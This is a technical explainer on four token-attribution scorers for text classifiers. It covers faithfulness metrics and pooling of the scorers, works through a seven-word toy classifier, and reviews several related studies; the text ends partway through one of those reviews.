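# Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion as scorers of rationale tokens, alone and pooled

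## Rationales, token scores and the tests of faithfulness

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a message as spam or not spam, a film review as positive or negative, or an abstract by its branch of medicine. Most current classifiers are neural networks built on language models, and nobody can tell why one made a particular decision by reading its millions of parameters. One common remedy is to score each word of the input by its importance to the decision and show the reader the highest-scoring words. A method that produces these scores is called a feature attribution method, or scorer. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion are four widely used scorers. They often rank the words of a text differently, so researchers have tried pooling them.

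The classifier reads a review as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the one-line review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", each of the eight words is one token. The classifier outputs a probability for each category, say 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative" (all numbers for this review are invented). The predicted class is then "positive", but the output doesn't show which words were responsible.

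A rationale is the set of tokens shown as the explanation of a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained a neural model to extract rationales that were short, coherent and sufficient for making the same prediction. Its predictor received only the extracted words. The four scorers are applied to an existing classifier that reads the whole text, so the words they select may not be the ones the classifier used. Evidence that people mark by hand is also called a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with these human rationales, and much of the later work uses its tests.

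### From scores to a rationale

Suppose a scorer gives the words of the review these scores for the class "positive":

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The usual next step is to keep the k tokens with the highest scores, whatever their position. With k = 2, this top-k rule selects "acting" and "superb". The alternative is to add up the scores in every unbroken run of k tokens and keep the run with the highest total. Here that run is "is superb", with a total of 0.65.

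A smaller choice is whether "highest" refers to the signed score or its absolute value. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) sorts by absolute value. Under that rule the rationale becomes "superb" and "drags", and one of the two words counts against the prediction it should explain.

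People find unbroken spans easier to read. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) showed readers rationales from 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension items and asked them to guess the label. Readers labelled 92% of the film reviews correctly from contiguous rationales produced by the researchers' own system, compared with 87% from scattered (top-k) words. On the comprehension items, they rated contiguous rationales 3.68 out of 5 for readability and scattered ones 2.50. For a classifier trained on rationales alone, Jain and colleagues judged top-k slightly better overall, but with gradient scores, contiguous spans did better on four of their five datasets.

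The rationale length k is also set by convention. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Jain and colleagues did nearly the same, but used 20% of the text for datasets without human rationales.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Acting" and "superb" look like good reasons to call a review positive, so the rationale is plausible, meaning it matches what people would mark as important. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model used. If the classifier had learned from its training data that reviews containing "but" tend to be positive, and relied on that pattern, the faithful rationale would be "but", which most readers would reject.

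Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would perform better, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its predictions.

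A method that agrees more closely with human rationales can be less faithful to the model. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how much each token draws on the others. Attention weights came closer to the human rationales (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores), but LIME did better on a test of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129).

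### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

That test was comprehensiveness, one of two that DeYoung and colleagues defined. Write p(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the rationale held the words that mattered, deleting it should cost the prediction a lot of probability, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Keeping only the rationale should cost little, so lower sufficiency is better, which is an unlucky choice of name. For the review, where p(x) = 0.90:

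| Rationale | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| is superb | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| superb, drags | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| plot, but | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Both tests reject "plot, but". They disagree about the first two rows, which is common enough that most studies report both numbers.

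Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. Deleting "drags" alone might raise the probability to 0.97, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.07. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give a real example of negative sufficiency, a film review for which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone yield a higher probability of "positive" than the whole text does. They interpret a value of zero to mean that the other words add nothing, a positive value to mean that those words support the prediction, and a negative value to mean that they count against it. Sufficiency therefore depends on the other words as well as the rationale.

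Because a single k is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues also take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The "soft" version of both tests, which appears in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), avoids the cut-off by perturbing tokens according to their weights. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats deletion tests as specific diagnostics, not conclusive tests of faithfulness, partly because a text with words missing may be unlike the model's usual input.

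Papers use different versions of sufficiency, which matters when comparing their scores. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) subtract the drop from 1, so that higher is better, and count a negative drop as zero. They then normalise the result against the empty input. They motivate this step with a classifier of personal attacks that predicts "no attack" when it receives no text. For one harmless comment, an empty rationale scored a near-perfect 0.971 on the reversed scale because the classifier's default answer was correct. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) adopt this normalised form in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) keeps the original direction but divides the drop by p(x).

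If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty review, the rationale "acting, superb" has any of these sufficiencies:

| Version | Calculation | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.90 − 0.84 | 0.06 | lower |
| *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.07 | lower |
| Carton and colleagues, reversed | 1 − 0.06 | 0.94 | higher |
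| Carton and colleagues, normalised | (0.94 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) | 0.85 | higher |

The 0.60 in the last row is the reversed sufficiency of the empty review, 1 − (0.90 − 0.50).

Even within one version, scores from two classifiers are not readily comparable. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that add up four inputs, each set to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4; the second has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The exact importance of every input is known, so a perfect explanation exists for both models. Deleting inputs from most to least important and averaging the drops in output gives the first model a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90. The gap comes entirely from the second model's reliance on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the tokens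 could reach for that model and text. For one text and one classifier, this cannot change the ranking of scorers, because every score gets the same linear adjustment, but averages over many texts can shift.

### Where the scores come from, and how they differ

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one number in its input changes very slightly and the rest stay fixed. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each number in that list has its own gradient. When the gradient is large, a small change to that number would change the prediction a lot.

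The four scorers fall into three of the families that Sun lists:

- Gradient methods (gradient-times-input and integrated gradients) work out scores from gradients with respect to the embeddings.
- Perturbation methods (occlusion) delete or mask a token and record how much the output changes.
- Surrogate methods (LIME) fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on many altered copies of the text and use that model's weights as scores.

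The choice of scorer determines which tokens a reader sees as the model's reasons. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied five scorers to DeBERTa-v3, a language model that sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on that task. They used gradient-times-input, LIME, occlusion, attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and SHAP, which credits each token with its average effect across many combinations of tokens. For one correctly classified abstract per category, they took each scorer's top 20 tokens and computed the Jaccard index (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) for every pair of scorers. The mean was 0.27, about what two full lists of 20 would give if they shared eight or nine tokens.

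All five scorers selected "metastatic" in an abstract on facial melanoma. In the abstract from the vaguest category, "general pathological conditions", no token made all five lists, and the index for LIME and occlusion was 0.036, almost no overlap. The classifier was right each time, but a doctor who asked why it had chosen that category would have got a different answer depending on the scorer. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues also conclude that scorers agree more in categories where the classifier is more accurate. Five abstracts are too few to establish that, but they do show that large disagreements occur.

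### Three ways of pooling

Faced with several rankings, one can try to use them all. Suppose three scorers, A, B and C, divide a total score of 1 among three words of the review, and the rationale is to be a single word:

| Word | A | B | C | Average | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 2 |
| superb | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 5 |
| acting | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2 |

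Averaging the scores selects "but", because A's one large score outweighs those of the other two scorers. Different methods score on different scales, so their scores have to be normalised before they are averaged. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* normalises three sets of word scores, two of them from LIME and integrated gradients, and then takes either the mean or the maximum for each word. Scores of opposite sign can also cancel out. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of scores v, v and −2v, whose mean is zero even though every method scored the feature as important. It instead averages rankings by absolute value and penalises features on whose sign the methods disagree.

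Voting on ranks discards the size of the scores. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, "superb" wins easily and the size of A's 0.80 has no effect. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, and give more weight to the methods that do better on several quality tests. They used tabular data such as credit records, so their results may not carry over to text.

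The third way is to choose one scorer for each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras run every scorer, build a rationale from each, mask the rationales one at a time, and keep the one whose removal changes the classifier's output most. In the example, deleting "but" might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.87, and deleting "superb" might lower it to 0.45. The procedure then keeps "superb", as the vote did. If the classifier had depended on "but" instead, the procedure would have kept A's choice, while a vote would still have chosen "superb" because the other two scorers picked it.

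Whether pooling makes sense also depends on why the scorers differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of them compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. It treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share things like the baseline input, the neutral text against which they measure importance. Averaging an occlusion score with a gradient score combines the effect of removing a word with the effect of slightly changing its embedding.

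## Four scorers and their pool on a seven-word toy classifier

If a classifier added a fixed amount for every word, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME would all return those amounts. Their scores differ when two words provide the same evidence, when a word's effect levels off, or when several words affect the output only in combination. This section uses a small invented classifier with all three features, whose formula is short enough to work out every score by hand. The scorers' formulas come first, and in each one F(x) is the output to be explained, either the probability of the predicted class or the raw score from which the model computes it.

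### Gradient-times-input

Gradient-times-input multiplies each number x_ik in the embedding of token i by its gradient and adds up the products:

score of token i = Σ_k x_ik · ∂F/∂x_ik

Gradient-times-input comes from linear models, where practitioners multiply a coefficient by the value of its feature to see what that feature contributed. One forward run of the classifier gives F, and one backward run gives all the gradients, however many tokens the text has. The main setting is which classifier output to use as F. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, for example, use the raw class score for the gradient and a probability for occlusion.

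The product is an extrapolation, equal to the amount by which F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and F kept changing at the rate measured at the full text. That rate often changes along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example F = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Shrinking x to zero lowers F by 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, so gradient-times-input gives a score of only 0.034.

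### From embedding numbers to one score per token

Another choice is whether to add up the products or take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the products are 0.5 and −0.4 for "superb" and 0.2 and 0.2 for "acting". The sums are 0.10 for "superb" and 0.40 for "acting", so "acting" ranks higher, but the norms are 0.64 and 0.28, which reverses the order.

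A norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, which is why Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues chose the sum. When a word has several tokens, a further step combines their scores. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) ran all four scorers on generative language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and combined token scores into word scores before picking the top words.

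### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over many points instead of measuring it only at the full text. The points lie on a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

score of token i = Σ_k (x_ik − x′_ik) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_ik dα

At α = 0 the classifier receives the baseline, and at α = 1 the real text. In between, all the embeddings are faded toward the baseline by the same proportion. In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the only point is the full text, and the method reduces to gradient-times-input.

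The integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Along the line from x′ to x, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of each gradient times the total change in its embedding number, so adding up those rates over the whole line gives the total change in F. In the flattening-curve example, integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. Token scores keep this property only if each one is the sum of the scores for that token's embedding numbers.

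Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off.

For text they use a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros, which no real text has. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They also recommend a baseline at which F is close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself. The choice of baseline can change the scores completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of F = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1. From a baseline of (0, 0) each input gets 0.5, but from (1, 0) the second input gets the full 1, because only the second input changes.

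### Occlusion

Occlusion takes one token away and records the fall in the output:

score of token i = F(x) − F(x without token i)

For a text of n tokens, occlusion needs n + 1 forward runs and no gradients. The important setting is what replaces the token. One can delete the token, which shortens the text, or put something neutral in its place, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues do with the model's mask token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens that could fill that position, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Its score compares the log-probability of a model's response with and without knowledge of the token.

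Whatever the replacement, occlusion tests each token in a single context, the otherwise complete text.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes many words at a time and works out afterwards what each one was worth. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text of d different words:

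1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, each equally likely, and delete s words chosen at random.
2. Run the classifier on what is left and record the output.
3. Give this sample a weight that depends on how much of the text survives.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit minimises

Σ_j π_j (F(x_j) − β₀ − Σ_i β_i z_ji)² + λ‖β‖²

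where z_ji is 1 if word i is present in sample j and 0 if not. The weight is π = exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. The default width ν is 0.25 (the software multiplies distances by 100, so the setting reads 25). For a seven-word text, a sample with one word missing gets a weight of 0.96, one with three missing 0.62, and one with six missing 0.05. The penalty λ is 1, which hardly matters next to 5,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words, which they select with a lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.

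LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it gives one score per distinct word, whereas the other methods score each position separately. Its results also carry sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples increases, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of d, so 5,000 samples guarantee little for a long text. They also see no principled way to choose the width ν. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when it is above 0.2.

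### What each scorer costs

For a text of 200 different tokens, with 100 points for integrated gradients and LIME's default sample size, the costs are:

| Scorer | Model runs | For 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | 100 forward, 100 backward |
| Occlusion | n + 1 forward | 201 forward |
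| LIME | N forward | 5,000 forward |

A pool of all four needs 5,302 forward and 101 backward runs, and LIME accounts for 94% of the forward runs. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues limit LIME to 1,000 samples. They call this well above the software's default, but Mardaoui and Garreau give that default as 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 5,000 samples, and explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took them under three seconds on a laptop.

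### The toy classifier

Take the review "Superb, brilliant, tidy, funny, worth every penny" and label its seven words a to g in order. The classifier gives it a raw score for "positive" of

F = (a + b − ab) + 0.3c + 0.4(2d − d²) + efg

Each letter is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent. Only integrated gradients uses values in between, which represent a faded embedding. With every word present, F = 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.7, and with no words it is 0. One number per word replaces the embedding, so there is no need to choose between a sum and a norm.

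The four parts of F behave differently:

- "Superb" and "brilliant" (a, b) are redundant. Either one earns the full point, and the other adds nothing.
- "Tidy" (c) is additive. It is worth 0.3 whatever else is in the text.
- "Funny" (d) is saturated. Its contribution rises quickly at first and has levelled off at 0.4 by the time the word is fully present.
- "Worth every penny" (e, f, g) is a conjunction. The phrase earns a point only if all three words are there.

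With all four scorers, a word's score for a sum of parts is the sum of its scores for each part, so we can treat each part separately. For LIME, this requires leaving out the preliminary selection of K words.

LIME here is a linear fit to F on all 128 combinations of present and absent words, in its simplest form, without weights or penalty. Each word is present in 64 of the combinations and absent from 64, and every combination of the other words occurs once in each half. The best-fitting coefficient for a word is therefore the mean of F over the 64 texts with it minus the mean over the 64 without it. In game theory, this is the Banzhaf value, the average difference a word makes when every combination of the other words counts equally.

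#### Redundancy: a and b

The gradient of F with respect to a is 1 − b. In the full text b is 1, so the gradient and gradient-times-input are both 0. Occlusion also scores a at 0, because b alone still adds 1.0 to F when a is deleted. The same holds for b, so both scorers give both words a score of 0, although deleting the pair would lower F by 1.0, more than a third of its value.

For integrated gradients, a and b both equal α on the way from the baseline to the text, so the gradient 1 − α falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. For LIME, the pair is worth 1 whenever a is present. When a is absent, the pair is worth 1 only if b is present, which happens half the time, so it averages 0.5. The difference between the two cases is again 0.5.

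#### An additive word: c

The gradient is 0.3 everywhere, and deleting the word costs 0.3 in every context. All four scorers give 0.3.

#### Saturation: d

The gradient is 0.8(1 − d), which is 0 at d = 1, so gradient-times-input gives the word a score of 0. Occlusion compares d = 1 with d = 0 and gives 0.4. Integrated gradients averages 0.8(1 − α) from α = 0 to α = 1, which also gives 0.4. LIME never uses values between 0 and 1, so the curve between them doesn't affect its score, which is also 0.4.

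#### Conjunction: e, f and g

The gradient for e is f × g, which is 1 at the full text. Deleting e breaks the phrase and lowers the classifier's output by 1.0. Gradient-times-input and occlusion therefore each give e a score of 1.0. They do the same for f and g, so each method's scores total 3.0 for a phrase that adds only 1.0 to the output.

Integrated gradients averages α² over the line and gives each word 1/3. Among LIME's 128 texts, e changes the output only when f and g are both present, which is true of a quarter of them, so its score is 0.25.

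The scorers differ more as the phrase gets longer. Each word in a phrase of p words gets 1 from gradient-times-input and occlusion, 1/p from integrated gradients and 1/2^(p−1) from this form of LIME. For a five-word idiom, those scores are 1, 0.20 and 0.06. When any one of p words is enough on its own, integrated gradients and LIME give the same fractions, but gradient-times-input and occlusion give 0.

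### Four scorers, four rankings

| Scorer | a, b (each) | c | d | e, f, g (each) | Total | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.30 | e, f, g > c > a, b, d |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.70 | e, f, g > d > c > a, b |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2.70 | a, b > d > e, f, g > c |
| LIME, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.45 | a, b > d > c > e, f, g |

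No two rankings are the same, though each scorer correctly computes the quantity it defines. Gradient-times-input and occlusion differ only where the classifier saturates. Both differ from integrated gradients and LIME where words are redundant or act in conjunction. Only the totals for integrated gradients match F, as completeness requires.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general account of such disagreements. It proves that eight common scorers, including these four, all fit a linear model to the classifier near the input. The scorers differ in which altered inputs count as near and in how they measure the error of the fit. Gradient-times-input uses only inputs scaled down by a tiny amount, while integrated gradients uses every scaling from zero to the full input. Both fit the linear model to the classifier's gradients. Occlusion changes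 one feature at a time and LIME changes random subsets, and both fit the model to the classifier's outputs.

The scorers agree on c because a linear model can match a linear classifier everywhere, which it can't do for a curved one. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without saying which altered inputs matter. The usual tests of a rationale delete or keep several words at once. Occlusion never runs the classifier on such texts, so a good occlusion score for each word is weak evidence about the set as a whole.

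### Settings that change the ranking

The LIME row depends on the unweighted fit. Mardaoui and Garreau derive exact formulas for the coefficients under the default sampler and weights, assuming many samples and no penalty. For the toy classifier their formulas give:

| | a, b (each) | c | d | e, f, g (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unweighted, all 128 texts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| LIME, default sampler and weights | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

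The phrase moves from last place to first because the default settings favour texts with few deletions. In those texts f and g are usually still present, so deleting e lowers the score, while deleting a usually has no effect because b is still there. This brings LIME closer to occlusion. Even c no longer gets exactly 0.3, because the linear fit spreads its errors on the phrase and the redundant pair over all the words. Two people who both report using LIME could therefore show different rationales for this review if their settings differ.

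The ranking from integrated gradients depends on the number of points. With five points, a and b score 0.40 each, d scores 0.32, and e, f and g score 0.44 each, so the phrase comes first too. The total is 2.74, only 1.5% above the correct 2.70. It passes the 5% check because the phrase gets too much and the redundant and saturated words get too little, so the errors partly cancel. The ranking matches the main table only with 14 or more points. Sundararajan and colleagues' minimum of 20 is enough for this classifier, but a correct total does not guarantee a correct ranking.

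### Which rationale is better?

With k = 3, gradient-times-input and occlusion select {e, f, g}, "worth every penny", while integrated gradients and unweighted LIME select {a, b, d}, "superb, brilliant, funny". The formula for F lets us compare the two sets exactly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop when a set is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only that set is kept, both measured here in F instead of probability.

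| Three words | Selected by | Cost of removing them | Loss from keeping only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, f, g | gradient-times-input, occlusion | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| a, b, d | integrated gradients, unweighted LIME | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| a, b, e | none | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| a, c, d | none | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| average over all 35 possible sets | | 1.33 | 1.66 |

Removing {e, f, g} leaves a score of 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7, and removing {a, b, d} leaves 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Kept alone, the phrase scores 1.0 and {a, b, d} scores 1.4, so {a, b, d} does better on both tests. The phrase does slightly worse than three words picked at random, even though each of its words has the highest possible occlusion score. After e is removed, removing f and g doesn't lower the score further. Gradient-times-input and occlusion count the same point three times, once for each word, and so fill the whole rationale with the phrase.

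The best set to remove is {a, b, e}, or the same set with f or g in place of e, because removing it takes out both redundant words and breaks the phrase with a single deletion. The best set to keep is {a, c, d}, or the same set with b in place of a, because one redundant word is enough and part of the phrase would be useless. But removing {a, c, d} lowers the score by only 0.7, the least of all 35 sets, and {a, b, e} kept alone does no better than the phrase. A rationale can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without any fault in the scorer.

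The verdict on the scorers also changes with the length of the rationale. The cost of removing the top k words is:

| k | Gradient-times-input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LIME, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

When only one word is selected, no scorer can beat occlusion on this test, since its score is exactly the drop in the classifier's output when that word is removed. Integrated gradients and LIME select a or b, and removing either one doesn't lower the output while the other is still there. When four words are selected, all the scorers select different sets, and integrated gradients selects the best possible set, which is a, b, d and one word of the phrase.

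### Pooling the four

For three-word rationales, averaging the scores does not help. In the ranks below, 1 is best and tied words share the mean of the places they occupy:

| | a, b (each) | c | d | e, f, g (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Mean rank | 3.88 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Both averages return {e, f, g}, the worse of the two proposals on both tests. With raw scores the margin is wide, because the 1.00s from gradient-times-input and occlusion outweigh everything else. Rescaling each scorer's values to run from 0 to 1 before averaging narrows it to 0.54 against 0.50 for a and b, but the phrase still wins. With ranks the decision is close. Each word of the phrase has ranks 2, 2, 5 and 6, and each redundant word has 6, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The pool has no way to tell that the agreement between gradient-times-input and occlusion comes from a shared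 blind spot for redundancy. (The general algebra of averaging belongs with the image experiments that test it.)

Per-text selection by removal, the procedure of Chrysostomou and Aletras, runs the classifier with each proposed set of words deleted and selects the set whose deletion lowers the score most. Deleting {e, f, g} lowers the score by 1.0 and deleting {a, b, d} lowers it by 1.4, so the procedure selects {a, b, d}. That set also does better when kept alone, a test the procedure did not use. The procedure needs one extra forward run for each different proposal, two in this case.

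Replacing unweighted LIME with default LIME leaves integrated gradients as the only scorer that proposes {a, b, d}. The phrase's lead in the averages grows, to a mean rank of 2.75 against 4.25 for d, the next-best word. Selection still returns {a, b, d}, because only one scorer has to propose it. The difference between averaging and selection is larger at four words. With the original pool, mean ranks give the phrase plus one redundant word, and removing that set lowers the classifier's output by 1.0. Selection gives integrated gradients' set, and removing it lowers the output by 2.4.

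Selection can only choose from what the scorers propose, though. Removing the best three words lowers F by 2.0, and no scorer finds those words. Testing all 35 sets would be easy for this review, but there are more than 10^27 ways to choose 20 tokens from 200. Better scores for single words would not solve the problem either. The words e, f and g have the same role in F, so any scorer that treats them alike gives them equal scores, and only an arbitrary tie-break can put one of them in the rationale without the others. Whether f is worth including depends on whether e is already there, and no list of single-word scores can record that dependence.

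## The scorers used alone, under several tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't repeat the toy review's exact comparison on a real classifier, because nobody can write out the classifier's formula. They can instead measure how much the scorers agree, or test each scorer's output for faithfulness. In October 2026 Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues measured agreement among five scorers on medical abstracts.

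The researchers drew 1,000 abstracts per category from a corpus of 14,438 abstracts in five categories. The classifier, a version of DeBERTa-v3 with about 400 million parameters, takes an abstract and a description of a disease category and estimates the probability that the abstract fits the description. The researchers wrote five descriptions per category, averaged the five probabilities and chose the category with the highest average. The classifier correctly labelled 85.7% of the cancer abstracts, 84.2% of the cardiovascular ones, 76.7% of the digestive ones, 74.5% of the neurological ones and 6% of those in "general pathological conditions".

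Three of the five scorers are among the four compared here (the study left out integrated gradients). On the one abstract examined in each category, the Jaccard overlap between their top-20 lists was:

| Pair | Cancer | Digestive | Nervous | Cardiovascular | General | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, gradient-times-input | 0.185 | 0.318 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.28 |
| LIME, occlusion | 0.200 | 0.315 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.036 | 0.23 |
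| Gradient-times-input, occlusion | 0.368 | 0.238 | 0.291 | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.29 |

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that scorers from the same family agree most, but their results give this little support. Mean overlap was 0.31 for SHAP and LIME and 0.30 for the two scorers that use gradients. It was almost as high, at 0.29, for gradient-times-input and occlusion, which come from different families, and only 0.23 for LIME and occlusion, which both alter the text and rerun the classifier. These differences are small compared with the variation across the five abstracts, where the overlap for SHAP and LIME alone ranged from 0.136 to 0.529.

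The reported link between agreement and accuracy depends largely on the general abstract, where the mean overlap across all ten pairs of scorers was 0.17, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the others. Most of that difference comes from pairs that do not include gradient-times-input. The average overlap between gradient-times-input and the other four scorers was 0.27 on the general abstract, compared with 0.26 to 0.31 elsewhere. For the remaining six pairs, the average was 0.11 on the general abstract, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 elsewhere. Low agreement may therefore indicate low accuracy for some sets of scorers but not for others.

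Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers are right, since two of them can share a blind spot, as gradient-times-input and occlusion did on the toy review. The study did not test faithfulness and lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency as future work. In one example, the classifier labelled an abstract about the safety of outpatient lung biopsies as cancer, and SHAP gave "biopsy" the highest score. The researchers write that this one word tips the prediction, but they do not report masking it and rerunning the classifier, which would have tested the claim directly.

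### Six small language models and seven prompts

In May 2026, Shilpika and colleagues tested the faithfulness of scorers on language models that generate text. The scorers had to explain the probability of a fixed response to a prompt, rather than the probability of a class. Shilpika and colleagues compared their own probabilistic scorer with gradient-times-input, LIME and occlusion. They also included gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They used seven prompts, including a trick question about the year Albert Einstein visited Mars, and six models, ranging from GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, to Qwen3, with 1.7 billion.

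The tests were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the normalised deletion curve of Edin and colleagues, and infidelity. Infidelity measures how far the token scores are from predicting the change in output when the input is altered at random. It is the squared difference between the predicted and actual change, averaged over many alterations, so lower is better.

Shilpika and colleagues report that their scorer does better than the others, or nearly as well, in most cases. They present the results as charts, without a table of scores, and do not rank gradient-times-input, LIME and occlusion overall. Seven prompts would be weak evidence for such a ranking. The deletion test may also favor their scorer, because both replace tokens instead of removing them. The scorer also takes a lot of computation, which they measure in GPU hours.

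### All four scorers on facts, word pairs and biographies

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues give numbers for all four scorers. They used six generative models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and three tasks:

- Known: complete a fact, such as the sport that LeBron James plays.
- LongRA: produce a word related to earlier ones, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan" and "capital", with an irrelevant sentence in between.
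- WikiBio: continue a Wikipedia text for ten tokens.

The paper's own scorer, Noiser, adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures how much the probability of the original output falls. It uses the same noise strength for every token, set just low enough that no single noisy token changes the prediction.

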